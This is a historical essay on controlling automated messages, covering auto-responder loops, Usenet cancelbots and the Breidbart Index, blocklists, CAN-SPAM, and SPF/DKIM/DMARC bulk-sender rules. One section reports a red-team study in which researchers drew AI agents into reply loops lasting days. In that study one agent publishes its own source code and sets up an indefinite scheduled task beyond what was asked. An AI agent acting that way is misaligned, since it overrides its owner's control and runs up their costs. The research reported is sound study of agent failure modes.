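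Operators followed the rules less well when breaking them mainly affected other people. An auto-responder that answers a message from a mailing list annoys the sender but does little harm to its owner. Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, told a mailing list for network operators that anyone who liked to send "gentle reminders" about this could now cite a standard. Three years later, the French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2007), in *RFC 3834*, complained that everyone who posted to a list still received holiday notices from strangers, and blamed auto-responders written by interns who had not read the RFC. These complaints don't measure how common the problem was, but they suggest that self-interest was not enough to keep people to the rules when the software lacked the right defaults.

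The rules are also weaker against deliberate abuse. Return addresses are easy to forge, so an attacker can send messages in Ana's name to thousands of auto-responders that will all reply to Ana. Moore acknowledged that the recommendations could limit this damage but not prevent it. The weekly limit stops each program from replying to Ana repeatedly, but Ana still receives thousands of first replies.

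There is little record of the damage early email loops caused. Moore mentions "occasional incidences" of them without giving dates or figures. Depew's program, which posted 200 messages to Usenet in 1993, is an unusual case in which the count was recorded.

### AI agents that keep replying

AI agents can now hold conversations that older auto-responders could not, and researchers have deliberately drawn them into loops. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents of Chaos* how they got the idea from a false alarm. Two of their agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other on the chat service Discord, and the agents' owner panicked and shut one down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages.

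The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. Next they asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux, which began treating its own earlier messages as the work of a second Flux and posted its source code for comparison. The exchange ended by itself after about six minutes. Finally, they told each agent to reply to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

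That is only about as much text as a short novel, and the agents were following instructions. The experiment is better evidence that nothing stopped a loop once it began than that agents start loops on their own. But someone other than the agents' owner started the loop, so one person could run up costs for another. Flux also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

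An AI agent that answers email without a person's involvement is an automatic responder by Moore's definitions, and it should label its replies `auto-replied`. The ban on answering such messages suits agents less well, because a holiday notice needs no answer, but two agents arranging a meeting may need several replies, and a strict ban would end the conversation after the first. A limit on the number of turns allows useful exchanges and still stops reply loops.

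Popular software for building agents already offers such limits, including a maximum number of turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK and a maximum number of iterations in LangChain. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers sometimes leave these limits out, set them so that they have no effect, or apply them to the wrong part of the program. In the bisheng project, the code called a language model again each time the model requested another web search, with no limit on searches. Each call included all the earlier messages, so each call cost more than the last. If every search added 1,000 tokens, ten calls would process about 55,000 tokens of accumulated messages and a hundred would process about five million.

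Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults of this kind in 47 of them (0.7%). The true share may be higher, because their tool looked only for loops visible in the code. These faults could cause loops but are not evidence that any occurred, and many involve one agent repeating its own steps rather than two agents replying to each other. It is unclear whether the protocols that connect agents to each other and to outside tools, such as A2A and MCP, contain an equivalent of the NOTICE rule.

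## Usenet: a counting rule and volunteer cancelbots

In 1994, people posting the same advertisement to thousands of discussion groups became a serious problem on Usenet. The owner of a badly written auto-responder has a reason to fix it, because it fills their own mailbox. The advertisers had no such reason to stop, because other people stored the copies and had to read past them. The people who ran Usenet's servers agreed on how many copies were too many, and a few volunteers ran cancelbots, programs that ask servers to delete other people's posts.

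### How servers passed on posts and deleted them

Usenet was a network of thousands of servers with no central computer. Universities, companies and internet providers ran their own servers, which held copies of posts sorted by subject into newsgroups. Each server passed new posts to its neighbours, which passed them to theirs. Every post had a unique message ID, which let servers reject posts they already had, and a `Path` line listing the servers it had passed through.

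An author who wanted to withdraw a post therefore had to reach every server that held a copy. As Skirvin (1999) explains in *Cancel Messages*, authors did this by sending an ordinary post with an extra line, `Control: cancel`, followed by the ID of the post to delete. Each server that accepted cancels deleted the post and passed the cancel on. According to Anderson (1996), in *The cancel Message*, servers forwarded a cancel even if they had never seen the original post, because the cancel might arrive before the original did.

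Servers were supposed to ignore a cancel unless it appeared to come from the original author, but they checked lines that the sender wrote. Southwick (1996), in *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ*, describes how cancelbots got round this check by making their cancels appear to come from the author. Anyone else could do the same. Skirvin writes that Usenet's designers had not thought much about security because it hadn't seemed necessary. Usenet had to rely on etiquette instead, and Anderson called cancelling another person's message "a definite no-no".

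### From ARMM to Cancelmoose

Richard Depew wanted to relax that etiquette. In a moderated newsgroup, a moderator approves each post before it appears. Depew proposed that moderators could instead let posts appear and then cancel any that broke the group's rules. Templeton, in *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, recalls that the idea was controversial because it reminded people of censorship.

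Depew wrote his cancelbot, ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation), to cancel posts from sites that let people post anonymously. On the night of 30 March 1993, it caused the accidental flood of 200 messages to news.admin.policy. According to *ARMM*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, its test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages, so it responded to each message it sent with another. Each new message added text to the headers of the last one, until the headers filled several screens. The flood crashed at least one mail system and angered people who paid line charges to receive Usenet. ARMM lacked the kind of check for automatic messages that `vacation` programs already had.

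The next floods were deliberate. On 18 January 1994, a system administrator at Andrews University posted a religious warning to every newsgroup. On 12 April, the Arizona lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their services for the US green card lottery. According to Techdirt's *Usenet Has To Figure Out How To Deal With Spam*, a programmer they hired wrote a script that posted the advertisement separately to 5,500 newsgroups. Goldman's *War of the Cancelbots* estimates that the lawyers reached 5,000 to 6,000 of the 9,000 existing newsgroups.

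Angry users sent the lawyers so much email that their provider's computer crashed repeatedly, and after three days the provider closed their account. But Canter and Siegel claimed to have made over $100,000 from the advertisement, and they started a company to do the same for others and signed a book contract. Peer pressure had helped to restrain the people who wrote early crawlers, but Canter and Siegel were looking for customers, and the outrage brought them publicity.

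Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, wrote a tool for cancelling this kind of spam. In mid-1994 an anonymous volunteer known as Cancelmoose began cancelling mass postings and announcing the cancels publicly. According to *San Francisco Editorial* (Handler, 1995), a mailing-list message, Cancelmoose sent the cancels through a server at the Norwegian university where Gulbrandsen worked. By January 1995, American Lawyer Media (1995) was reporting a fairly wide consensus that Usenet could not tolerate spamming. Cancelmoose objected only to repetition, whereas Depew had tried to cancel posts because of where they came from. An objection to repetition was probably easier to accept for people who disagreed about what others should be free to say.

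Chris Lewis, a Canadian computer security consultant, became the most prominent canceller almost by accident. In December 1994 an attacker cancelled every message in two newsgroups and then flooded them with thousands of posts. Lewis did much of the cleanup and, according to Skirvin, realised afterwards that he had written a fully working cancelbot.

### Counting copies

Seth Breidbart invented a formula for measuring how excessive a set of posts was. The Breidbart Index (BI) is the sum, over all the copies of a message, of the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy went to:

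BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here *k* is the number of copies, and n₁ is the number of newsgroups that received the first copy. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Lewis, 1998) gives the example of one copy posted to 9 groups and another to 16, which together have a BI of 3 + 4 = 7. The table shows how the index applies to other cases.

| What someone posts | Newsgroups reached | Calculation | BI |
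|---|---|---|---|
| One copy to 20 groups | 20 | √20 | 4.5 |
| 20 copies to one group each | 20 | 20 × √1 | 20 |
| 4 copies to 9 groups each | 36 | 4 × √9 | 12 |
| 9 copies to 4 groups each | 36 | 9 × √4 | 18 |
| Canter and Siegel's advertisement | about 5,500 | 5,500 × √1 | 5,500 |

The square root makes a cross-post, which is a single post listing several newsgroups, count for less than separate copies posted to the same groups. A server receives a cross-post only once, and people who read several of the groups see it once. Twenty separate copies take twenty times the space, and someone who reads all twenty groups sees the message twenty times.

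Volunteers could cancel a message once its BI reached 20 over 45 days. A single post could not reach 20, because it would have had to go to 400 newsgroups, which Usenet's software did not allow. The 45-day window caught people who spread their copies out over time. Lewis advised advertisers to cross-post to no more than 10 groups, once every two weeks. Four such posts fit into 45 days and have a combined BI of about 13, well below the threshold.

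The threshold had changed over time. In October 1995, someone on a mailing list for network operators asked for a concise definition of spam, and the internet engineer Paul Vixie replied with the cancellers' rules (reproduced in full in Vixie (1995), *Legislative Relief*). The cancellers had recently cut the limit from 25 separate copies to 20, and they still used a second test for cross-posts. By 1998 the BI was the only test for both separate copies and cross-posts.

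Cancelmoose refused to set a fixed number, expecting people to post one copy fewer than the limit. Rahul Dhesi, an early supporter of cancelbots, thought more than five copies in ten days was too many. Southwick called 20 "a vague approximation only" and warned that if a few spammers stopped at 19, the limit would drop sharply. Having a fixed number mattered more than which number it was, because volunteers who never met could apply it without arguing over each case.

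The cancellers ignored a message's content. They treated a charity appeal posted too often as spam, but not a single offensive or off-topic advertisement. This made the rule easier to defend against accusations of censorship. Skirvin compares a spam cancel to stopping someone from using a megaphone in the middle of the night, whatever their message. Ignoring content also seemed legally safer. The best guess in 1999, untested in court, was that American law allowed volunteers to cancel posts for their quantity but not for their content.

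Cancellers still had to read posts to decide whether two were copies. Lewis counted posts as "substantively identical" if they advertised the same service, even if the wording differed. This left some room for judgement, but much less than a rule against bad advertisements would have.

### What cancelbot operators had to do

Operators agreed on a way to label their cancels. If a volunteer at example.org cancelled an advertisement, the main lines of the cancel might look like this:

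```
Path: example.org!cyberspam!not-for-mail
From: volunteer@example.org
Sender: advertiser@example.com
Message-ID: <cancel.123@example.com>
Control: cancel <123@example.com>
X-Cancelled-By: volunteer@example.org
```

The `Sender` line copies the advertiser's address to get the cancel past the server's check. The `X-Cancelled-By` line gives an address for reaching the person responsible for the cancel. Skirvin writes that an operator who ignored complaints sent there was breaking the rule, even if the address was correct.

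A cancel's message ID follows the $alz convention, named after Richard Salz, who wrote the server program INN. The operator puts `cancel.` in front of the original post's ID. If two volunteers cancel the same post, both cancels have the same ID, so a server that has accepted one rejects the other.

The word `cyberspam` in the `Path` line let administrators opt out of spam cancels. Servers did not forward a post to a site already named in its path. An administrator could ask the neighbouring server to treat `cyberspam` as another name for their site, and the neighbour would then not forward spam cancels to them. Other kinds of cancel had their own labels, so a site could accept some and refuse others.

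Skirvin also expected operators to post a public notice of their cancels with a sample of the spam, and to notify the poster and the poster's provider. In a newsgroup for abuse reports, anyone who had suffered consequences had the right to one reply. Skirvin advised new operators to ask themselves whether they could run the bot while drunk. They were also supposed to test their bots in a local newsgroup and follow every convention exactly.

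Experienced cancelbot operators generally would not share their programs. Skirvin compared sharing them to handing out loaded guns without safety catches. Koster had similarly opposed giving browser-based crawlers to the public. One misconfigured cancelbot had deleted everything posted from netcom.com, a large internet provider's domain. Southwick wrote in 1996 that volunteers confirmed spam themselves and then gave the message IDs to their programs. By 1999, Skirvin described programs that searched for matching posts on their own, which made careful testing more important.

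### Punishing the provider

Spammers could keep posting after their messages were cancelled or their accounts closed. Wired (1996) followed a spammer called Slaton, who lost an account after more than 1,300 complaints and soon signed up with a competing provider. Providers were easier to find than spammers and had more to lose, so administrators began to pressure them.

The sanction was called the Usenet Death Penalty. In its active form, volunteers cancelled every post from a provider, including those by customers who had done nothing wrong. In its passive form, described in *usenet death penalty*, servers ignored the provider's posts and did not pass them on. In *a public complaint against WorkGroup Solutions Inc*, Brown (1996) told a Linux mailing list that the most recent target had been Prodigy, and that these penalties were extremely effective and seldom lasted more than 24 hours.

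On Friday 1 August 1997, a loose coalition of administrators imposed the penalty on UUNET, the world's largest internet provider, to make it stop spam from its dial-up customers. In CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997), one administrator told Reuters that their server had just handled a million messages for the first time, of which 40% were spam, 40% were cancels and 20% were legitimate. The coalition's spokesman said that about half of all cancels were for spam from UUNET dial-up accounts. If that held for this server, cancels for UUNET's spam made up about 20% of its messages, the same share as legitimate messages.

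Four days later, UUNET (1997) said in a press release that it already had a zero-tolerance policy and that more than 99% of its spam investigations involved a reseller's customers. It announced new technology to identify the source of spam and began blocking posts from senders it could not authenticate. Its single-user dial-up customers could not post through its servers until it had a way to verify their identities. UUNET denied that it had ignored complaints, but the timing suggests that the penalty at least made it act sooner.

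CompuServe faced the same threat in 1997 and also tightened its controls. Netcom faced it in February 1998. Fewer than half a dozen of its customers were sending 20,000 to 40,000 copies of spam a day, according to Doug Mackall, the activist who posted the warning. InternetNews' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998) reports that Netcom, which had 500,000 customers, installed filtering software before the deadline. Mackall said that within a week it had gone from one of the three largest sources of spam to outside the top 20. He wasn't a neutral source, since he had made the threat, but he had little reason to flatter Netcom.

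In January 2000, administrators gave @Home, the cable internet service run by Excite@Home, until 18 January to close a loophole that let spammers use other customers' network addresses. InternetNews' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000) noted that this might require new hardware, which would cost more than installing a filter. The penalty would also cover customers of Rogers and Shaw, two Canadian companies that offered @Home, although the organiser admitted that both usually responded well to complaints.

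Critics saw this as vigilantism. Dave Hayes, who represented the free-speech group Freedom Knights, called the action against UUNET the worst censorship the internet had seen. He argued that free speech included unsolicited advertising. UUNET objected that the administrators were blocking posts whether or not they were spam, said their actions were illegal, and said it would refer the matter to the authorities.

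Tom W. Bell of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the penalty. In *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty* (Bell, 1998), he complained that reporters kept describing it as automatic, when each administrator could choose to take part or ignore it. He called the penalty "self-regulation at its best" because people were exercising their right not to associate with those who broke customary norms. He also thought that administrators who honoured a penalty without considering the reasons for it would arguably be negligent.

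Bell's defence depends on administrators making a choice, but he quotes a news report in which Vixie said that most of them didn't know what a cancel message was. If so, many servers deleted UUNET customers' posts because their software accepted cancels by default. The penalty was voluntary for well-informed administrators but hardly for the others, and innocent customers had no choice at all. The penalty worked partly through those customers' complaints to the provider, and the UUNET coalition's spokesman said its purpose was to "mobilize the user base".

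### The 1998 moratorium

The volunteers' success also let providers leave the work to them. A server that ignores all cancels can still benefit from them, because a neighbour that accepts cancels may delete an advertisement before passing it on. Lewis complained that more and more sites were turning cancels off while relying on the cancellers.

On 3 April 1998, about 40 volunteers stopped cancelling spam, hoping to force providers to filter it themselves. Glave's *Campaign sends tsunami at growing spam problem* reports Lewis's prediction that servers would crash and many users would be angry. The volunteers told providers to stop their own customers from sending spam and recommended several tools, including NoCeM, which Cancelmoose had written.

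NoCeM used lists of unwanted posts published by people whom users or administrators chose to trust. A newsreader hid the listed posts, and a server running NoCeM could delete them. One list could cover many posts, whereas every copy of a spam post needed its own cancel. A server that accepted cancels deleted posts unless its administrator opted out, while NoCeM did nothing until someone chose a list. That answered part of the objection to cancelbots, but it also meant that people had to set NoCeM up. In 1996, only one Unix newsreader supported it.

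The moratorium is the closest this history comes to a natural experiment, because enforcement stopped while the rule stayed the same. It was supposed to make the volunteers' bots unnecessary, since the flood of spam should have pushed providers into filtering if they had been free-riding. Wikipedia's *Chris Lewis (Usenet)* calls the moratorium unsuccessful, and bots were still cancelling spam more than two and a half years later. In *What causes these messages?* (Mathisen 2000), a server administrator asked about "kazillions" of error messages in a log, and the sample came from a spam cancel that followed the $alz convention.

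There is little evidence of how much spam rose in April 1998 or how many servers crashed. The volunteers had warned providers in advance, sites that used NoCeM were unlikely to notice, and other people may have continued cancelling. The outcome is therefore better evidence about the providers than about the cancelbots. Providers did change when a death penalty threatened their own customers' posts, as Netcom had two months earlier. But a general flood of spam hurt every provider at once, and each could wait for others to act.

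### Why cancelling declined

Cancellers had made a forbidden technique respectable, and other people then used it for their own purposes. Kevin Jay Lipsitz, a spammer, cancelled posts that complained about his spam. An anonymous user deleted posts from newsgroups about sex, calling them "indecent filth". Someone cancelled posts that quoted secret texts of the Church of Scientology, and Skirvin thought the evidence pointed to the Church. In September 1996, attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels with made-up labels that imitated `cyberspam`, and some of the labels were ethnic slurs. Lewis reposted almost all of the deleted messages.

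The anonymous programmer HipCrime published a cancelling program called NewsAgent for anyone to use, under the slogan "if one may cancel, all may cancel". According to Skirvin, the theory was that enough abuse would make sites turn cancels off. The volunteers had countermeasures, including a bot called Dave the Resurrector that reposted cancelled messages in the newsgroups for administrators. They also used the Usenet death penalty against forged cancels in December 1999, and two large Indian providers quickly blocked the route a customer was using to send them.

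But a server's safest defence against forged cancels was to ignore all cancels. America Online and the Usenet search service Dejanews were doing so by 1999, and EarthLink had joined them by January 2000. This protected their users from forged cancels but also made honest spam cancels less useful. Administrators could trust the labels on cancels only if forgers did not copy them, because nothing in the cancel message itself could prove who had sent it.

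The work was also unpleasant and unpaid. Skirvin warned new operators to expect floods of hostile email and attempts to break into their networks. He told them to get an unlisted phone number and a good lawyer, and to make sure their employers wouldn't fire them at the first complaint. Lewis described years of effort with little progress. The system depended on a few dozen people accepting these conditions, so it was always likely to lose volunteers.

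Meanwhile, Usenet was losing users. Spammers collected email addresses from posts, and Templeton recalls that some people left as a result while others hid their real addresses, which made private replies harder. According to Techdirt's *Imminent Death of Usenet Again*, published in 2000, spam and an influx of newcomers from AOL had driven many people away. Its writer had moved to email lists, where receivers were developing their own blocklists and other conditions for accepting mail.

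The counting rule failed almost immediately as a voluntary limit on advertisers, and not because Usenet declined. Committed spammers never kept to it, so volunteers had to enforce it. It worked much better as an agreement among cancellers about what they could delete. Templeton thought cancelbots had brought newsgroup spam under control, and in 2002 Lewis said that Usenet spammers had become unsuccessful while email spammers were still common. The improvement did not last everywhere. A reader commenting on Techdirt in 2020 remembered finding even the discussion groups full of spam.

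The agreement lasted after most of its readers had left Usenet. In January 2018, Skirvin was still posting Lewis's thresholds there every week, with the text unchanged since November 1998. Google Groups, which once gave many people access to Usenet, no longer supports new Usenet posts, according to a notice above its copy of Skirvin's guide to cancels.

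## Email: conditions set by the receiver

Whoever runs the server that holds a recipient's mailbox can refuse an email on their own, whereas Usenet's volunteers had to get thousands of servers to delete an advertisement. Mail operators first asked senders to behave, much as Usenet's administrators had, and later made good behaviour a condition of delivery.

### Appeals to senders

The idea of refusing mail is older than the appeals. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Postel (1975) pointed out that a computer on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, had to read every message addressed to it, even from a machine that was faulty or "simply annoying". Postel suggested counting the unwanted messages from each source and telling the network to refuse that source once the count passed a threshold. A CircleID article credits the memo with predicting local blocklists and limits on sending rates.

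By the 1990s, strangers were emailing advertisements for profit, and some engineers tried to dissuade them. In *DON'T SPEW*, an RFC that set no standard, Hambridge and Lunde (1999) asked would-be bulk emailers to consider whose resources they would be using and what would happen if everybody did the same. These were good questions, but they gave spammers no reason to stop.

Many spammers offered to remove anyone who asked from their lists. Hambridge and Lunde describe tests of this with new addresses used for nothing else. In over 80% of cases, a removal request brought a flood of spam, usually from other senders. Replying showed that someone read mail at the address, which made it more valuable to spammers. Even an honest opt-out didn't stop other companies from sending spam.

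Another idea was to label advertisements in the subject line so that people could filter them. California required the label "ADV:" from 1999. But a filter that relies on the label blocks senders who comply and lets through rivals who leave it out. Labels were also poor evidence that a sender was honest. Hambridge and Lunde reproduce the headers of a sports-betting advertisement that had "Ad:" in its subject line and a link for removal. It came from a machine called `209.214.12.258.com`, a name that looks like a network address but doesn't match the machine's real address.

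### Why spam paid

Hambridge and Lunde estimated that an American paper mailing cost about $1 per recipient, while bulk email cost the sender about a hundredth of a cent per recipient. They gave no sales figures, so the example below assumes that one recipient in 50,000 buys something and that each sale earns $20 before mailing costs.

| A million messages | Email | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending | $100 | $1,000,000 |
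| Sales | 20 | 20 |
| Earnings from sales | $400 | $400 |
| Profit or loss | $300 profit | $999,600 loss |
| Sales needed to break even | 5 | 50,000 |

The paper advertiser has to pick people who might be interested, but the spammer has no reason to take anyone off the list. If each recipient takes two seconds to delete the message, together they spend about 556 hours, so a spammer who heeded an appeal to manners would be giving up $300 to save other people's time.

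If receivers filter out three-quarters of a spammer's messages, sales fall from 20 to 5 and the profit disappears. Sending more messages doesn't restore it, because the cost rises with the volume. The spammer has to get past the filters or find a cheaper way to send, and in the 1990s spammers could do both by using other people's mail servers.

### Open relays and blocklists

A relay is a mail server that passes on messages for others. In the internet's early years, many servers did this for anyone, which was a useful courtesy when connections were unreliable. These servers were called open relays. A spammer could send one of them a single message addressed to a hundred people, and it would deliver all hundred copies. The relay's owner paid for the traffic, and the connection to the recipients' servers came from the relay, not the spammer.

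Hambridge and Lunde told administrators to reject any message if neither its sender nor its recipient belonged to their domain. The IETF published fuller advice for mail servers in the same year. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still cite that advice and bar mail sent through insecure relays. Within a few years, people came to see running an open relay as an offence rather than a favour, although the software still worked the same way.

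Blocklists gave administrators a reason to close their relays. A blocklist publishes the network addresses of machines that its operators consider sources of spam. Mail servers check it through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. When a machine at 192.0.2.44 connects, the receiving server reverses the numbers and looks up `44.2.0.192.blocklist.example`. If the name exists, the machine is on the list and the server can refuse its mail. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, so even a small server can use the judgement of people who study spam full time.

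The best-known early list was the Realtime Blackhole List of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which Paul Vixie co-founded in the late 1990s. It listed spammers, open relays and providers that served spammers. Like the Usenet Death Penalty, it put pressure on providers by making their customers suffer. Media3, a web-hosting company, sued MAPS for listing address ranges that included customers who had sent no spam. In 2001 a federal court in Massachusetts declined to order MAPS to remove the ranges while the case continued.

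The marketing company e360 Insight did better at first when it sued Spamhaus, another blocklist operator. It won $11.7 million in 2006 after Spamhaus stopped defending the case, but an appeals court cut the award to three dollars in 2011.

Mail servers that used a blocklist also depended on whoever ran it. In August 2003 the operator of the Osirusoft list, which was under attack, shut it down by listing every address on the internet. Servers that still consulted it began refusing legitimate mail.

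Blocklists also had a more basic weakness, which was that they identified machines. A spammer could move to a new address, and whoever used the old one next had to deal with the listing.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

In 2003 the United States Congress turned several of the old appeals into law with the CAN-SPAM Act. The Act requires commercial email to have accurate headers, an honest subject line and a working way to opt out, and senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. It allows a business to send the first message without consent, and it overrode stricter state laws, including one in California that would have required consent in advance. If 10,000 businesses each sent someone one lawful message a year, that person would get about 27 a day and have to opt out from each sender separately.

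The Act's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to the whole country from the same day, while filters were improving and spammers were moving to hijacked computers around the world. Spam kept growing for years afterwards. One of the sharpest falls came in November 2008, when network providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled much of the world's spam. Global volume temporarily dropped by more than half. The Act probably did more to make established companies offer working opt-outs than to reduce spam.

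A law against spam also depends on finding the spammer. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, advised against a national do-not-email list. It expected spammers to mine the list for addresses and said email first needed a way to authenticate senders.

### Checking one message with SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Three systems now do this together. Suppose a bakery that owns the domain bakery.example sends a newsletter with these details:

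```
Sending machine:  192.0.2.10
Return address:   bounces@mail.bakery.example
From:             news@bakery.example
DKIM signature:   d=bakery.example
```

The receiving server goes through these steps:

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine. The server takes the domain in the return address, mail.bakery.example, and looks up which network addresses its owner allows to send mail. The list includes 192.0.2.10, so SPF passes.
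2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a cryptographic signature. The bakery signed the message with a private key, and the server finds the matching public key in the bakery's DNS records. The signature is valid, so the bakery's key produced it and nobody has since changed the signed parts.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the "From" line, which is what people see. The server compares the domain there with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. They "align" if they belong to the same organisation. Both do here, though one would be enough.
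4. The server decides what to do with the message. If DMARC had failed, the server could have consulted the preference in the bakery's DMARC record, which is `p=none` (no preference), `p=quarantine` (treat as suspicious) or `p=reject`.

The alignment step matters because anyone can pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain. Without alignment, a spammer could authenticate one domain and write another in the "From" line, as Herr and Levine (2026) explain in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard. The table shows typical results for several messages.

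| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's newsletter | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass |
| A forgery in the bakery's name, sent from spammer.example | Pass, not aligned | Pass, not aligned | Fail |
| The newsletter, forwarded by a university to a former student | Fail | Pass, aligned | Pass |
| The baker's post to a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass for the list's domain, not aligned | Fail | Fail |
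| Spam from bakery-offers.example, which the spammer owns | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass |

The last row shows the main limit of authentication. A spammer can register a domain, publish the right records and pass every check. Herr and Levine write that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, not that the message is safe or wanted. DMARC also doesn't catch lookalike domains or a false display name, such as "Your Bank" in front of a spammer's own address, and it doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign.

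Authentication is still useful because it lets a receiver link mail to a domain, though not to a person, and build a reputation for that domain. Complaints about bakery-offers.example count against that domain even if the spammer changes machines, and forgeries that fail the checks need not count against the bakery. Engineers are now trying to give web bots a similar signed identity.

### The bulk-sender rules

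For years senders could choose whether to use these systems. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that Google would require them for anyone who sent Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Yahoo announced similar rules jointly with Google, and Microsoft followed in 2025. The table draws on Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's policies.

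| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | No number given | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaints | Below 0.3%, preferably below 0.1% | Below 0.3% | No figure given |
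| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail | One click for marketing mail, though a request by email is acceptable | A clear and easy method |

All three accept a DMARC record with `p=none`, so senders must publish a record but don't have to ask receivers to reject forgeries.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Google adds up all mail from the same main domain. A business that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain in one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo refuses to give a number, which avoids the problem Cancelmoose saw on Usenet, where people could stop just below a known limit. According to Mailgun, an email-sending company, Yahoo's Marcel Becker thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass mailings should consider itself a bulk sender.

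The complaint rate is the share of messages that recipients report as spam. If a sender's 10,000 messages all reach the inbox, 30 complaints produce a rate of 0.3%. Yahoo counts only mail delivered to the inbox, so if it put 8,000 of those messages in the spam folder instead, six complaints would be enough. This is close to Postel's 1975 proposal, except that the count now comes from recipients.

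One-click unsubscribe follows RFC 8058. The bakery's newsletter includes a header with a web address for unsubscribing and a second header, `List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`. When a reader presses the unsubscribe button in Gmail, Gmail sends that address a POST request, the kind used to trigger an action, and the bakery's server removes the reader without showing another page. Security software often opens the links in incoming mail with GET requests, so if a GET were enough, it could unsubscribe people who had clicked nothing.

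The rules also make opting out safer than it was in the 1990s. Gmail shows its unsubscribe button only for messages that pass Gmail's checks, and a sender who ignores unsubscribe requests is likely to get complaints. Google and Yahoo ask senders to honor these requests within two days, while the CAN-SPAM Act allows ten business days. Yahoo also tells senders everywhere to follow the Act, so its delivery rules have extended an American law to people the law does not bind.

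Google's penalties depend on which rule a sender breaks. Google may reject mail that fails authentication or send it to the spam folder. A sender without one-click unsubscribe, or with a complaint rate above 0.3%, loses Google's help with delivery problems. A high complaint rate also makes the sender's later messages more likely to end up in spam.

### Did senders comply?

The threat of refusal had worked for Google before. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that an earlier rule, which required some form of authentication, had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google recorded a further 65% fall under the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. If the 65% and the 265 billion use the same baseline, about 143 billion still arrived. Google also said that 50% more bulk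 senders had started following best practice. Google is reporting on its own policy, and Valimail sells authentication services, but no outsider could count Gmail's incoming mail.

DMARC records are public, so outsiders can count them, but raw totals can mislead. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes surges of up to millions of records that mostly disappeared within a few quarters. Some of these surges occurred when one large operator published a single record covering tens of thousands of names. The number of domains that ask for DMARC reports is probably a better sign of real use. In EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), that number rose 59%, from 347,602 in 2023 to 553,586 in 2026.

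Berezin, in an analysis for RIPE Labs, sees a clear jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived, but many domains did only the minimum. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which in Berezin's view "protects nobody". A domain that publishes it requests no action against forgeries and no reports about them.

Popular domains are more likely to have a DMARC record and to ask receivers to enforce it. DMARCguard (2026) scanned 5.5 million domains in February and found a record on 30.4% of them, but only 12.8% asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed. *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) found a record on 58.1% of the 100,000 most popular domains in August. Of the domains with a record, 64% asked for enforcement, which is about 37% of the whole group. Senders mostly did what receivers checked for, which was having a record.

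Enforcement has since become stricter. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reports that Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025 without changing the requirements. Microsoft first planned to put failing messages in the junk folder, but Spam Resource's *Cinco de Microsoft is here* (2025) reports that the company switched to rejecting them at the end of April 2025, days before the rules took effect. Microsoft's documentation is still inconsistent. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes outright rejection, while the company's policies describe the junk folder first and possible rejection later.

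The formal standard came last, as it had with robots.txt. Three new RFCs moved DMARC onto the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026). By then Google and Yahoo had required DMARC for more than two years, relying on an RFC that was only informational.

### Who gets to send mail

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft are gatekeepers because they handle so much mail that their conditions bind everyone else. There is a good case for letting them set conditions. They pay to store and filter the mail, and their users want less spam. The conditions are public, senders don't need advance approval, and Google returns error codes that identify the failed check. Google also applies the rules to its own business customers when they email personal Gmail accounts, and it refuses other email providers' requests to exempt their mail from filtering.

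Small servers have more trouble meeting these conditions. Someone who sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day still needs SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, and DNS records that link the server's name to its address and the address back to the name. The network provider usually controls the second record, so a person who runs a server at home may have to ask the provider to set it. Microsoft may also refuse connections from addresses that providers reassign between customers. A server that shares its address with a spammer also shares the spammer's bad reputation.

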